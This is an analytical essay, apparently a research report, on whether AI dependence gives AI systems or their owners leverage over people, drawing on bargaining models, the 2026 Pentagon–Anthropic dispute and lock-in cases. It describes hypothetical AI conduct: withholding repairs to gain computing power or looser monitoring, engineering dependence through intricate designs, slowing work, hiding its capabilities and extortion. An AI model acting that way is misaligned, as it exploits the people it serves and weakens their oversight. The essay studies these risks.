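In the first equation, doing tasks alone builds the person's skill, and delegating them reduces it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, the person delegates more when the AI's errors are smaller than their own and less when the AI's are larger. κ sets how fast this habit changes.

If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill settles at a single level. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates half of their tasks ends up with a skill of one third. But if the person adjusts the share based on results, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. As skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so the person delegates more and practices less.

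Small differences at the start can decide which outcome a person reaches. Suppose Δ is 2 and both the person and the AI have a skill of 0.5. The person will drift toward total delegation if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. With an AI of skill 0.8, the threshold for the same person is one ninth or lower, so a more skilled AI makes it easier to become dependent.

The early results give little warning. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI does better with it at first, but Huang and Vishnoi prove that after some point the same person would have done better without it. A more capable AI can delay that point. Their proof assumes that enough practice would eventually make the person better than the AI. If no engineer could ever match the AI, the grid might never run worse because of the lost skills, and the loss would show only when the AI stopped. Huang and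 Vishnoi meant the model to show general patterns and did not fit it to data on real workers.

The second model is about populations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask how much independence from AI natural selection would preserve among people. Staying able to manage without AI costs people a fraction c of their offspring in normal times. In each human generation there is also a probability u that AI fails, in which case only independent people have offspring. A family line in which a share f of people stay independent then has a long-run growth rate of

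u × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − u) × log(1 − cf).

This is highest when f equals u/c, or 1 if u is larger than c. Independence works like insurance, and people keep less of it as failures become rarer. Suppose c is 0.3 and there are fifty generations of AI systems in each human generation, or about one every six months. Selection then favors independence for everyone if each AI generation has a 1% chance of failure, but for only 32% of people if the chance is 0.2%.

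Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to restrict AI systems is proportional to the share of people who are independent. To keep control, people must restrict disobedient systems enough that obedient ones spread faster. In one of their examples, this requires more than 40% of people to be independent. If AI became more reliable and its failure rate fell to 0.2%, too few people would remain independent, and people would lose their ability to restrain AI even though nobody had decided to give up control.

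The model takes natural selection literally, which limits what it can predict. Selection acts through births, over generations of 25 to 30 years, and the model assumes that people who rely on AI have no children in a generation when it fails. Competition between companies is much faster, and a utility that failed would probably get help instead of disappearing. Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions because the real values are hard to estimate. The more general point does not depend on those values. As with the twenty utilities and their engineers, people have a reason to keep enough independence to protect themselves, but controlling AI may take more.

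### A crisis that nobody planned

AI can also contribute to a crisis without anyone intending one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a series of failures in November 2026. AI had recently helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Organizations hurried to install fixes before hackers could exploit the flaws, and this work caused some limited outages and delays. Waiting would also have been risky, because a published fix can help attackers find organizations' weak points. Google reported that hackers use AI to study fixes and work out which flaws they repair.

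The most prominent failure an official has attributed to this process was the November 17 outage of a National Security Agency network for classified communication. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after patching that followed the PHP alert, but the agency said the network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

The evidence does not cover the month's other large outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage and partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's own network grounded flights across the country. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

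If AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can safely repair them, organizations will have an obvious reason to use AI for the repairs as well. They would then depend on it more, and the next urgent fix would be harder to make without it. That last step is conjecture. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was still not as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Finding a flaw also did not give the finder exclusive control over the repair. When a startup said it had used AI to help find a flaw in the programming language Java, Oracle, which owns Java, released the fix.

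### Whether unplanned dependence could end in catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence will grow and that people could permanently lose any real influence over their future. They add that humanity might even die out if an economy run by AI outbid people for land and energy. They call this an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

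Some critics accept that unplanned dependence is a problem but doubt that it would be existential by itself. 80,000 Hours gives two possible reasons: AI systems that are not scheming may be very unlikely to cause anything so extreme, and advanced AI could help people solve the problem. An AI that faithfully served its user would be more like an extension of that person than a rival. It could warn a utility's managers that they were losing their fallback and help them keep it. Even if a few people ended up with nearly all the power, humans would still be in charge.

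Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. In the example of the twenty utilities, a loyal AI would correctly tell each manager that closing the team of engineers saves 2 million dollars. To do better, the utilities would need an agreement to keep their teams. Loyal AIs might help them negotiate and enforce one, but they might also help each utility get around it. Nobody knows whether such agreements become easier or harder to reach when everyone has a smarter adviser, and 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain.

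A utility that cannot refuse a demand is in serious trouble even if humanity as a whole is safe. If the critics are right that AI systems will remain obedient, the demand would come from whoever gives the AI its orders.

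## The view that the leverage belongs to the companies that own the AI

People who hold this view point out that the grid AI cannot collect what a utility promises it. It has no bank account, and it cannot sign a contract or sue a utility that breaks one. It runs on servers somebody else owns or rents, and its developer can retrain or replace it. A utility that badly needs the AI will therefore negotiate with the company that supplies it. That company can raise the price when the contract is renewed, train the next version to refuse certain tasks, or stop offering the service.

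Some of this power may belong to the lenders who finance data centers. Wee (2026), in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, describes how AI suppliers often use data centers that separate companies built with borrowed money, so lenders can influence whether a service continues after a default. When the British cloud provider UKCloud collapsed in October 2022, the government provided 20 million pounds of working capital to keep its services running until customers finished moving elsewhere in early 2023. Customers of an AI service might need longer, because exporting their data may not preserve what the model did for them.

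An AI could still bargain informally, for example by working slowly for operators who restrict it. But customers pay for prompt repairs, so a company that noticed the slowdown would have good reason to stop it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American military discovered how much it depended on one AI company, Anthropic. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used a version of Anthropic's Claude models made for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack targets by itself. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on those two. It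 argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3.

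Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found no basis for the first designation, which required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases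 since 2018.

### What each side stood to lose

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realized that they were potentially "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized for classified settings.

Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited sources who expected the military to wait three months or longer for a tool comparable to Anthropic's on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, thought certifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months, according to Fine Day Radio.

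A source close to the defense software company Palantir called installing a different model "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But Palantir had used Claude to build workflows in Maven, its system for the military, and would have to rebuild parts of that software, The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported. Users were also an obstacle. Air Force Times (2026) described some who were stalling and others who planned to return to Claude once the dispute was over.

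Anthropic could have tried to exploit those months by threatening to leave at once, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A threat might have failed anyway. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth announced that the company would keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A regional utility has no such power over its suppliers, so the ability to withdraw a service probably gives its owner much more leverage over a utility than over a national government.

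Anthropic also depended on the government, mostly for reasons other than its own military contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth had ordered every company that did business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and over a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. In late March, the California court suspended the measures that were under its review.

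The government could not quickly improve its own outcome if talks failed, so it worsened Anthropic's. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the designation, and wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The California court thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. His continued negotiation fits better with an attempt to get different terms.

The attempt failed, as Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. This fits Wagner's argument that economic dependence wins a political concession only if the dependent side would rather make the concession than bear the economic loss. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic did not get Anthropic what it wanted either, and it helped convince the Pentagon that it needed other suppliers.

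Claude was not a party to the contract or to either lawsuit. Its usefulness strengthened Anthropic's position, and the government directed its threats at the company.

### Influence over the next version

Both courts had to consider what an owner can do to an AI after delivering it. Michael at first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. But the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model running on military systems, or see what users ask it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions there. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

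In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over Claude was a security risk. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

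The D.C. Circuit majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but it held that the law concerns what the company does, whatever its reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. When Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes each new version and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and risking the label.

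The remark about amber helps explain when an owner has leverage. A customer with a copy that nobody else can switch off has a good fallback at first. Suppose the newest version is worth 100 to the customer, and the old copy, which the customer keeps if it refuses the owner's terms, is worth 80. An equal split of the gain from upgrading leaves the customer with 90. If rivals' newer systems later reduce the old copy's value to 40, the same split leaves the customer with 70, so the owner has gained leverage without doing anything to the copy.

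This reasoning applies to any company that supplies AI. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon, but a vendor that accepts every contract term still trains the next version of its model. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company". To have that control, the military would need to test new versions well enough to detect unwanted changes. It tests each version before approving it, and the California court noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would be insufficient.

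### Selling the remedy

A company might also gain leverage by selling protection against a danger that its own products increase. Intelligencer's *Worried About AI?*, a New York Magazine article from May 2026, makes this complaint about Mythos, an Anthropic model extremely good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but gave access only to trusted partners. Shortly afterward OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a model with similar abilities and urged companies to invest in AI defenses, which it sells. The article describes the same pattern in offices, where people use AI to summarize long emails that others wrote with AI.

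The article warns that only about five companies make the leading models, with three of them credibly near the frontier, so the companies whose products create the new demand are also the best placed to profit from it. It says this is not a conspiracy and compares it to personal computers, which also gave hackers more to attack and created a market for antivirus software.

The complaint is fairly weak as an accusation against Anthropic alone. The flaws were already in the software, and Anthropic announced the danger early instead of waiting until a repair was urgent. It also gave national security customers free help securing critical software. Leverage requires a supplier that nobody can replace, and OpenAI offered a similar model within weeks.

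The complaint is more convincing when applied to the industry as a whole. A hospital can choose between sellers of AI defenses, but attackers will have AI whichever seller it picks. Even if competition keeps the price of protection low, the hospital now needs something it did not need before.

An owner that restricts access to its model gains another kind of power, because it decides who gets to fix their software first. The companies' reason for restricting access is plausible, since a model that finds flaws for a hospital can also find them for the hospital's attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred others warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra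 model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Mythos also made Anthropic more useful to the government that was trying to exclude it. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. But the government kept defending the designations, so access to Mythos does not seem to have helped Anthropic much on that issue.

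The companies' joint statement of December 5, 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), concerns an even more widely shared problem. While testing unreleased models, each company discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. The weaknesses come from the mathematics itself and were not created by AI, and the companies said that the public faced no immediate threat. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They also urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics, and plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

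In this case, a remedy is available outside the companies too. The US standards agency NIST has published post-quantum standards, which organizations can adopt without buying an AI model. The companies' secrecy also fits their stated purpose. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of two attacks that affected no system in use. The companies are not publishing their methods for the December findings, which concern cryptography that people rely on every day.

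Their secrecy nevertheless leaves everyone else dependent on them for information. A bank deciding which systems to move first cannot examine the weaknesses, so it has to trust what the companies and the government choose to disclose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time the statement appeared. This advantage may be short-lived, however, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could too.

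### When the owner depends on the AI

This view assumes that owners know what their AI is doing and could manage without it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had not tailored that version to government work. When it learned of the refusals, it worked with the agency to enable those uses. OpenAI had more trouble in July 2026, when its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

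Other organizations felt the effects in both cases, so the owner was likely to find out. But if an AI made each program slightly harder for others to maintain, customers would have nothing obvious to report.

An AI company that has its models write its code also becomes a customer of its own product. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes software engineering in which AI agents increasingly plan, write and test code while people set the goals and requirements, and argues that this makes control over the conditions in which software is produced more strategically important. At an AI company, that software includes the programs that train and monitor the models. If its staff could no longer maintain those programs without the AI, the company would be in much the same position as the utility. It could fall back on an older model, but might then lose customers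 to competitors.

An owner and an AI could then both have leverage over the public. In the earlier blackout, people are at −40 without a deal, and the repaired grid is worth 100. If the AI obeys its owner, the owner and the utility split the gain of 140 equally, and people end up with 30. If the AI can instead hold back the repair, and the owner can neither force it nor replace it, three parties must agree, and an equal split gives each about 47. People then end up with about 7, because they have to satisfy two parties that can each block the repair. The AI might take its share as computing power or looser monitoring.

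The owner also loses, getting 47 instead of 70, so it has a good reason to keep a substitute available. If another model could make the repair in time at a cost of 10, the owner would never need to concede more than 10 to the AI.

That reason is much weaker before a crisis. While the grid works, an intricate design that discourages the utility from leaving brings the owner renewals and keeps the AI running, without the two needing to conspire. The owner has little incentive to find out whether the AI chose the design for that purpose. The owner might even encourage such choices by accident, if it judged new versions of the AI partly by how many customers stayed.

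## The view that mutual need and competition protect people

The AI that rebuilt the grid's software runs in a data center, which needs electricity from that grid. People built the data center and its chips, and they replace parts that fail. Those who take the hopeful view conclude that even an AI that didn't care about people would be foolish to demand too much from them. It would put its own supplies at risk, lose customers to rival AI systems that asked for less, and give up years of profitable trade.

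### Why AI might go on needing people

AI might need human workers even after it could do every job better than they can. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than others would. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. An AI with more valuable things to do might pay people to look after its servers for the same reason.

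The argument depends on what the AI is short of. The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity. Human workers need energy to live. If the energy that supports one technician could run machines that do twice the technician's work, an AI short of energy would do better without the technician. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They also expect people to stay better than AI at some tasks, perhaps delicate manual ones, for a while but not forever.

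Competition would help people even if AI needed very little from them. In the earlier blackout example, the original AI could not charge more than 2 billion dollars because a rival could restore power in time at that price. If two rivals could each do the repair for much less, each would rather cut its price than lose the job. This works only if the rivals understand the software well enough to repair it in time and do not agree to keep the price high.

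### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, worry mainly about violent conflict. Under today's law, companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain any that pursue goals of their own. An AI with such goals has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

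A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then develop a vaccine for a company in return for computing power, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

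That number holds only if a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but no number of trades might be enough. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, which is less than a side would gain by attacking. Trust would matter too, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by waiting for it.

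There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that generally finds that countries with closer economic ties fight less. But the people in these cases had roughly similar abilities. Salib and Goldstein mostly limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, which could do great harm but would risk a lot by fighting. A much more powerful AI might not need people or have any reason to fear them.

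Even where trade prevents violence, it leaves room for hard bargaining. With contract and property rights, the grid AI could collect what a utility promised it, so it would gain more from making the utility dependent on it. But Salib and Goldstein point out that courts could fine an AI that owned property, which might deter it from planting a fault. A fine would be much less likely to deter it from choosing an intricate design, because that is legal.

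### A superintelligence that lives off human output

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers an AI that is far more capable than any person, cares nothing for people, and wants their zinc to make paperclips. Thompson asks when it would stop short of taking everything, assuming a weaker position for people at each step of the analysis.

At first, people can still punish theft, and they will if they would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. An AI that expects this will buy the zinc instead of stealing it. Later, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which each AI limits what it takes so that people will stay.

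Then people lose the option of leaving. The AI still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything will produce less next time. Write S for what the AI gets by taking everything once, s for what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T for what it gets in every period by taking only part. If w is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, it will take only part when

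w × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

When S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, the AI will hold back if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. The same condition applies when people can leave, but s is then low because they have moved their production elsewhere. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, so that there is little to steal, and offering to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI will pay if it is patient enough and the zinc is worth more than whatever it could do elsewhere. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

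This argument is reassuring about total ruin but much less so about living standards. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, but argues that it would feed, heal and educate them as far as this raised their output. A utility that depended on an AI would be in a milder version of this position, and would pay as much each year as it could without going bankrupt.

A deliberate plan to create dependence takes years to pay off, so the patient AI that Thompson finds least dangerous is also the one most likely to think such a plan worthwhile. People also cannot credibly threaten to produce only for themselves unless they can live that way. A town that cannot run its water pumps without the AI, for example, could not carry out that threat.

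### An AI with no use for people

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that people could be safe even if AI no longer needed them, because as people lost influence, AI systems would have less reason to harm them, though doing so would be easier. Barnett compares people in that future with today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans. Others would have much more reason to oppose hunter-gatherers if they ran the world's major governments.

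People harm wild animals without having anything against them, for example by clearing a forest for farmland. Barnett gives three reasons why AI might treat people better than that. People, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might want a general rule against harming weaker agents, because newer systems will one day outclass them too. And people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep a place in an economy run by AI.

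Steven Byrnes, who debated the post with Barnett, objected that a peaceful bargain can still be extortion. An AI might offer not to start a pandemic if people doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer that deal to a pandemic, but the same AI or another one could demand much more five minutes later. AI systems might also make demands together, and people would have less to offer them over time.

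Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, but acknowledged that this claim needed a fuller defense. The hopeful view depends on this claim more than any other because, if it is true, people who had lost nearly all their leverage could still expect to gain from AI.

### What Mohseni's model measures

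Mohseni built a model to find out when that claim holds. It treats people as one party and AI as another, and they divide a single unit of resources between them. If people get a share x, their well-being is

1 − e^(−s × x),

where s is human productivity, meaning how much people can do with what they have. Each addition to their share helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their well-being was 0.632. This is the human baseline. AI raises s, so people can match their old lives with less. If s is 5, they need a fifth of the resources, and this amount is the matching share.

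The AI also loses if people get less than the sustaining share, which is the share they need to keep up the work, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. Its productivity then falls to a fraction θ of its full level. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. An AI with a θ of 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with a θ of 1 does not need them.

Each side also has a cost of disagreement. People's cost is the fraction of their baseline that they would lose if bargaining failed. The AI's cost is the fraction of its maximum possible output that people could destroy or prevent. The AI's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1, covers its other advantages in the talks, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

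Suppose the AI does not care about people, and that a breakdown would cost it nothing except their work. If it kept all the resources and had no help from people, it would produce a fraction θ of its maximum. If it gave them a share x that was large enough to keep them working, it would produce 1 − x of its maximum. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. People gain, compared with life before AI, only if x is more than the matching share. A deal can make both sides better off exactly when

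θ < 1 − the larger of the sustaining share and the matching share.

This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but the amount it could produce without them rises in the same proportion.

### An example

If human productivity is 5, the sustaining share is 0.05 and the AI's independence is 0.5, then the matching share is 0.2, and the condition holds because 0.5 is less than 0.8. Any share between 0.2 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off. At a share of 0.5, people's well-being would be 0.918, almost 50% higher than before AI.

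People may still get less than the matching share, because bargaining protects only their disagreement payoff, which is what they would have if the talks failed. Mohseni works out the division using Nash's rule with unequal weights. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get either their disagreement payoff or their well-being at the sustaining share, whichever is larger. The table compares this with bargaining on equal terms.

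| People's cost of disagreement | People if talks fail | People get, with equal bargaining power | People get, with AI power near its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the baseline | 0.506 | 0.761 | 0.506 |
| 80% of the baseline | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.221 |

People get more than 0.632 in both rows when power is equal, so the hopeful view is right about those cases, but they get less than 0.632 in both when the AI is much stronger. In the second row, they then get 0.221 although they would have accepted 0.126, because the AI still needs their work and has to give them enough to keep them working.

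The cost of disagreement Mohseni has in mind is what people might lose in a fight, or to an AI that outbids them for land, energy and materials. Lost skills can also count toward this cost, but that is an application of the model, not a claim Mohseni makes. In the first grid example, people could get 60 without the AI while they still had the old skills and 20 after they had lost them, which corresponds to a cost of two thirds. An AI or its owner could therefore move people toward the second row just by letting their fallback lapse, even if the AI became no more capable.

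Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but people who bargained with an uncaring AI got such a deal in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. Still, in the model, being needed often fails to protect people when the AI bargains well.

### Why competition helps only up to a limit

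If several AI systems want to work with people, they will bid against each other. In Mohseni's version, one AI wins people's help and the others have to produce without it. Each is willing to raise its offer until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens when people's share reaches 1 − θ. Competition gives people the whole value of their help but doesn't increase that value.

In the example, bidding would raise people's share to 0.5 and their well-being to 0.918. If the AI systems' independence rose to 0.9, the same bidding would give people a share of only 0.1 and a well-being of 0.393, well below the baseline, and more bidders would not change this. Bidding might also fail altogether, because copies of one model, or several models from one developer, may bargain as a single party.

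This limit applies to what AI systems will pay for human help. But when AI systems compete to repair a grid, they are selling and people are buying. That competition can keep repairs cheap however independent AI becomes, as long as the AI systems still want something that people have.

People also compete with each other. Suppose technicians in a hundred towns can all maintain data centers. If one town asks for more, the AI will go to another, and the towns will undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI needs maintenance. To have leverage, a supplier must control something that the AI can't get elsewhere, so the towns would have to bargain together. A company that made the only suitable chips would have leverage by itself.

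Very few humans may therefore have leverage over AI. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays above its baseline without any goodwill from the AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. The other 95% already need a great deal of goodwill to stay above theirs when the AI's independence is 0.5. The gap comes from the assumption that the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown, which is plausible for people who are easy to replace. The 95% would then depend on the 5% to share their gains.

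Competition among AI systems can even hurt people. Suppose some systems leave people a fifth of the resources and others leave them nothing. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones will spread unless punishment takes at least a fifth of their resources on average. Monitors who catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of their resources impose an average loss of only 15%. Mohseni adds that if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, punishment weakens as selfish systems become more common among the monitors.

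### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

An AI that needs people today might also promise them good terms in the future. But once it no longer needs them, it will have no reason to keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon and Robert Powell used it to explain some wars. A declining country may fight a rising one now because it can't count on good terms once its rival is stronger.

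Suppose people and an AI now share 100 units, with 60 for people and 40 for the AI. A more capable AI would raise the total to 200 but would then be strong enough to leave people with only 30. If people can foresee this and still stop the AI's development, they will stop it and keep their 60. Both sides would do better under a binding promise to give people 80, which would leave the AI with 120. But the AI might later be able to outwit whoever enforced the promise.

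Mohseni found that moderate goodwill can make this worse. In one computed example, when the AI gave people's well-being no weight, people stopped development at a loss to both sides in 65% of situations. This rose to 86% when the weight was 0.8, where 1 would mean the AI cared about nothing else. A fairly kind AI gave people a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose by letting it grow. The problem disappeared only once the weight passed about 0.995.

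Mohseni therefore recommends getting binding commitments while people can still stop the AI's development. Salib and Goldstein's contracts could help, but only while courts can enforce them, and Salib and Goldstein point out that neither side can credibly promise never to take over the courts. The utility faces a smaller version of this problem. In the first year it can refuse an upgrade and go back to the old software, so it can insist on good terms for later repairs. By the sixth year it would be asking for those terms without that option.

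### What the model assumes and what Mohseni concedes

Once AI no longer needs human work, people have leverage only if they can harm it. In the model, the AI will leave people above their baseline only if its need for them plus its cost of disagreement exceeds the matching share. If an AI has an independence of 0.9, its need for people is 0.1. If people could also destroy 15% of its potential output, the total would be 0.25, which is enough when the matching share is 0.2. But if the AI became ten times as capable and people could still do only the same amount of damage, the total would fall to 0.115, below the matching share. Mohseni does not count an arrangement that depends on the threat of damage as mutual benefit, because the AI would be better off without people.

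Without either kind of leverage, people have to rely on how much the AI cares about them. If human productivity is 5 and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, an AI with a capability of 10 must give people's well-being a weight of about 84% to keep them above the baseline, and one with a capability of 100 must give it 98%. The percentages depend on the units of measurement. The upward trend depends on assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people.

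Mohseni also assumes, without proof, that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and bargains better, while people can do less damage to it relative to its output and lose more if bargaining fails. Any of these assumptions could be false. For example, new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and then AI's dependence on people would never have to end. AI might also hide how capable it has become, which would make it harder for people to know when to act.

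The model also uses life before AI as its standard for comparison. Mohseni chose this standard because the hopeful view promises that people will gain from AI. Mohseni does not claim that meeting it would divide the benefits fairly. People could get more than they had before and still reasonably object to receiving a tiny part of a much larger economy.

Several objections succeed at least partly. Mohseni agrees that with growth, it would take relatively few resources to satisfy people, but an AI that didn't care about people would still have no reason to give up even a small amount for them. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the 84% in the example would not rise at all. Mohseni also agrees that laws would protect people if they still bound AI after people had lost their leverage. However, somebody would have to enforce those laws, and if the enforcer were another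 AI, people would depend on its goodwill instead.

The most important point to concede to Barnett is that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, failed bargaining ends their partnership but leaves them no worse off than if it had never begun. This is true only if people can still live as they did before AI. A utility that has lost its engineers cannot run without the AI, so its customers would lose power even if the AI did nothing more than leave.

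## What past cases of lock-in show about the use of leverage

The four views disagree about what a supplier will do once its customer cannot easily leave. Suppliers were in that position long before AI, and some exploited it. The threat from AI would look more serious if most suppliers in that position had made large, lasting gains, while the hopeful view would look stronger if most had held back or had lost the customer after making a demand.

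### A contractor who broke his own spreadsheets

David Tinley, a contract employee at a Siemens site in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, designed programs for the company and hid code in them that made them fail after a certain date. Siemens could not find the cause, so it had Tinley fix the failures. This went on from about 2014 until May 2016, according to *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2019).

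The programs were password-protected spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders. Kovacs reports in *Former Siemens Contractor Sentenced to Prison for Planting Logic Bombs* that some spreadsheets needed fixing while Tinley was out of town, so he gave Siemens staff the password, and they found the code. Siemens reportedly spent tens of thousands of dollars investigating. Tinley pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $7,500.

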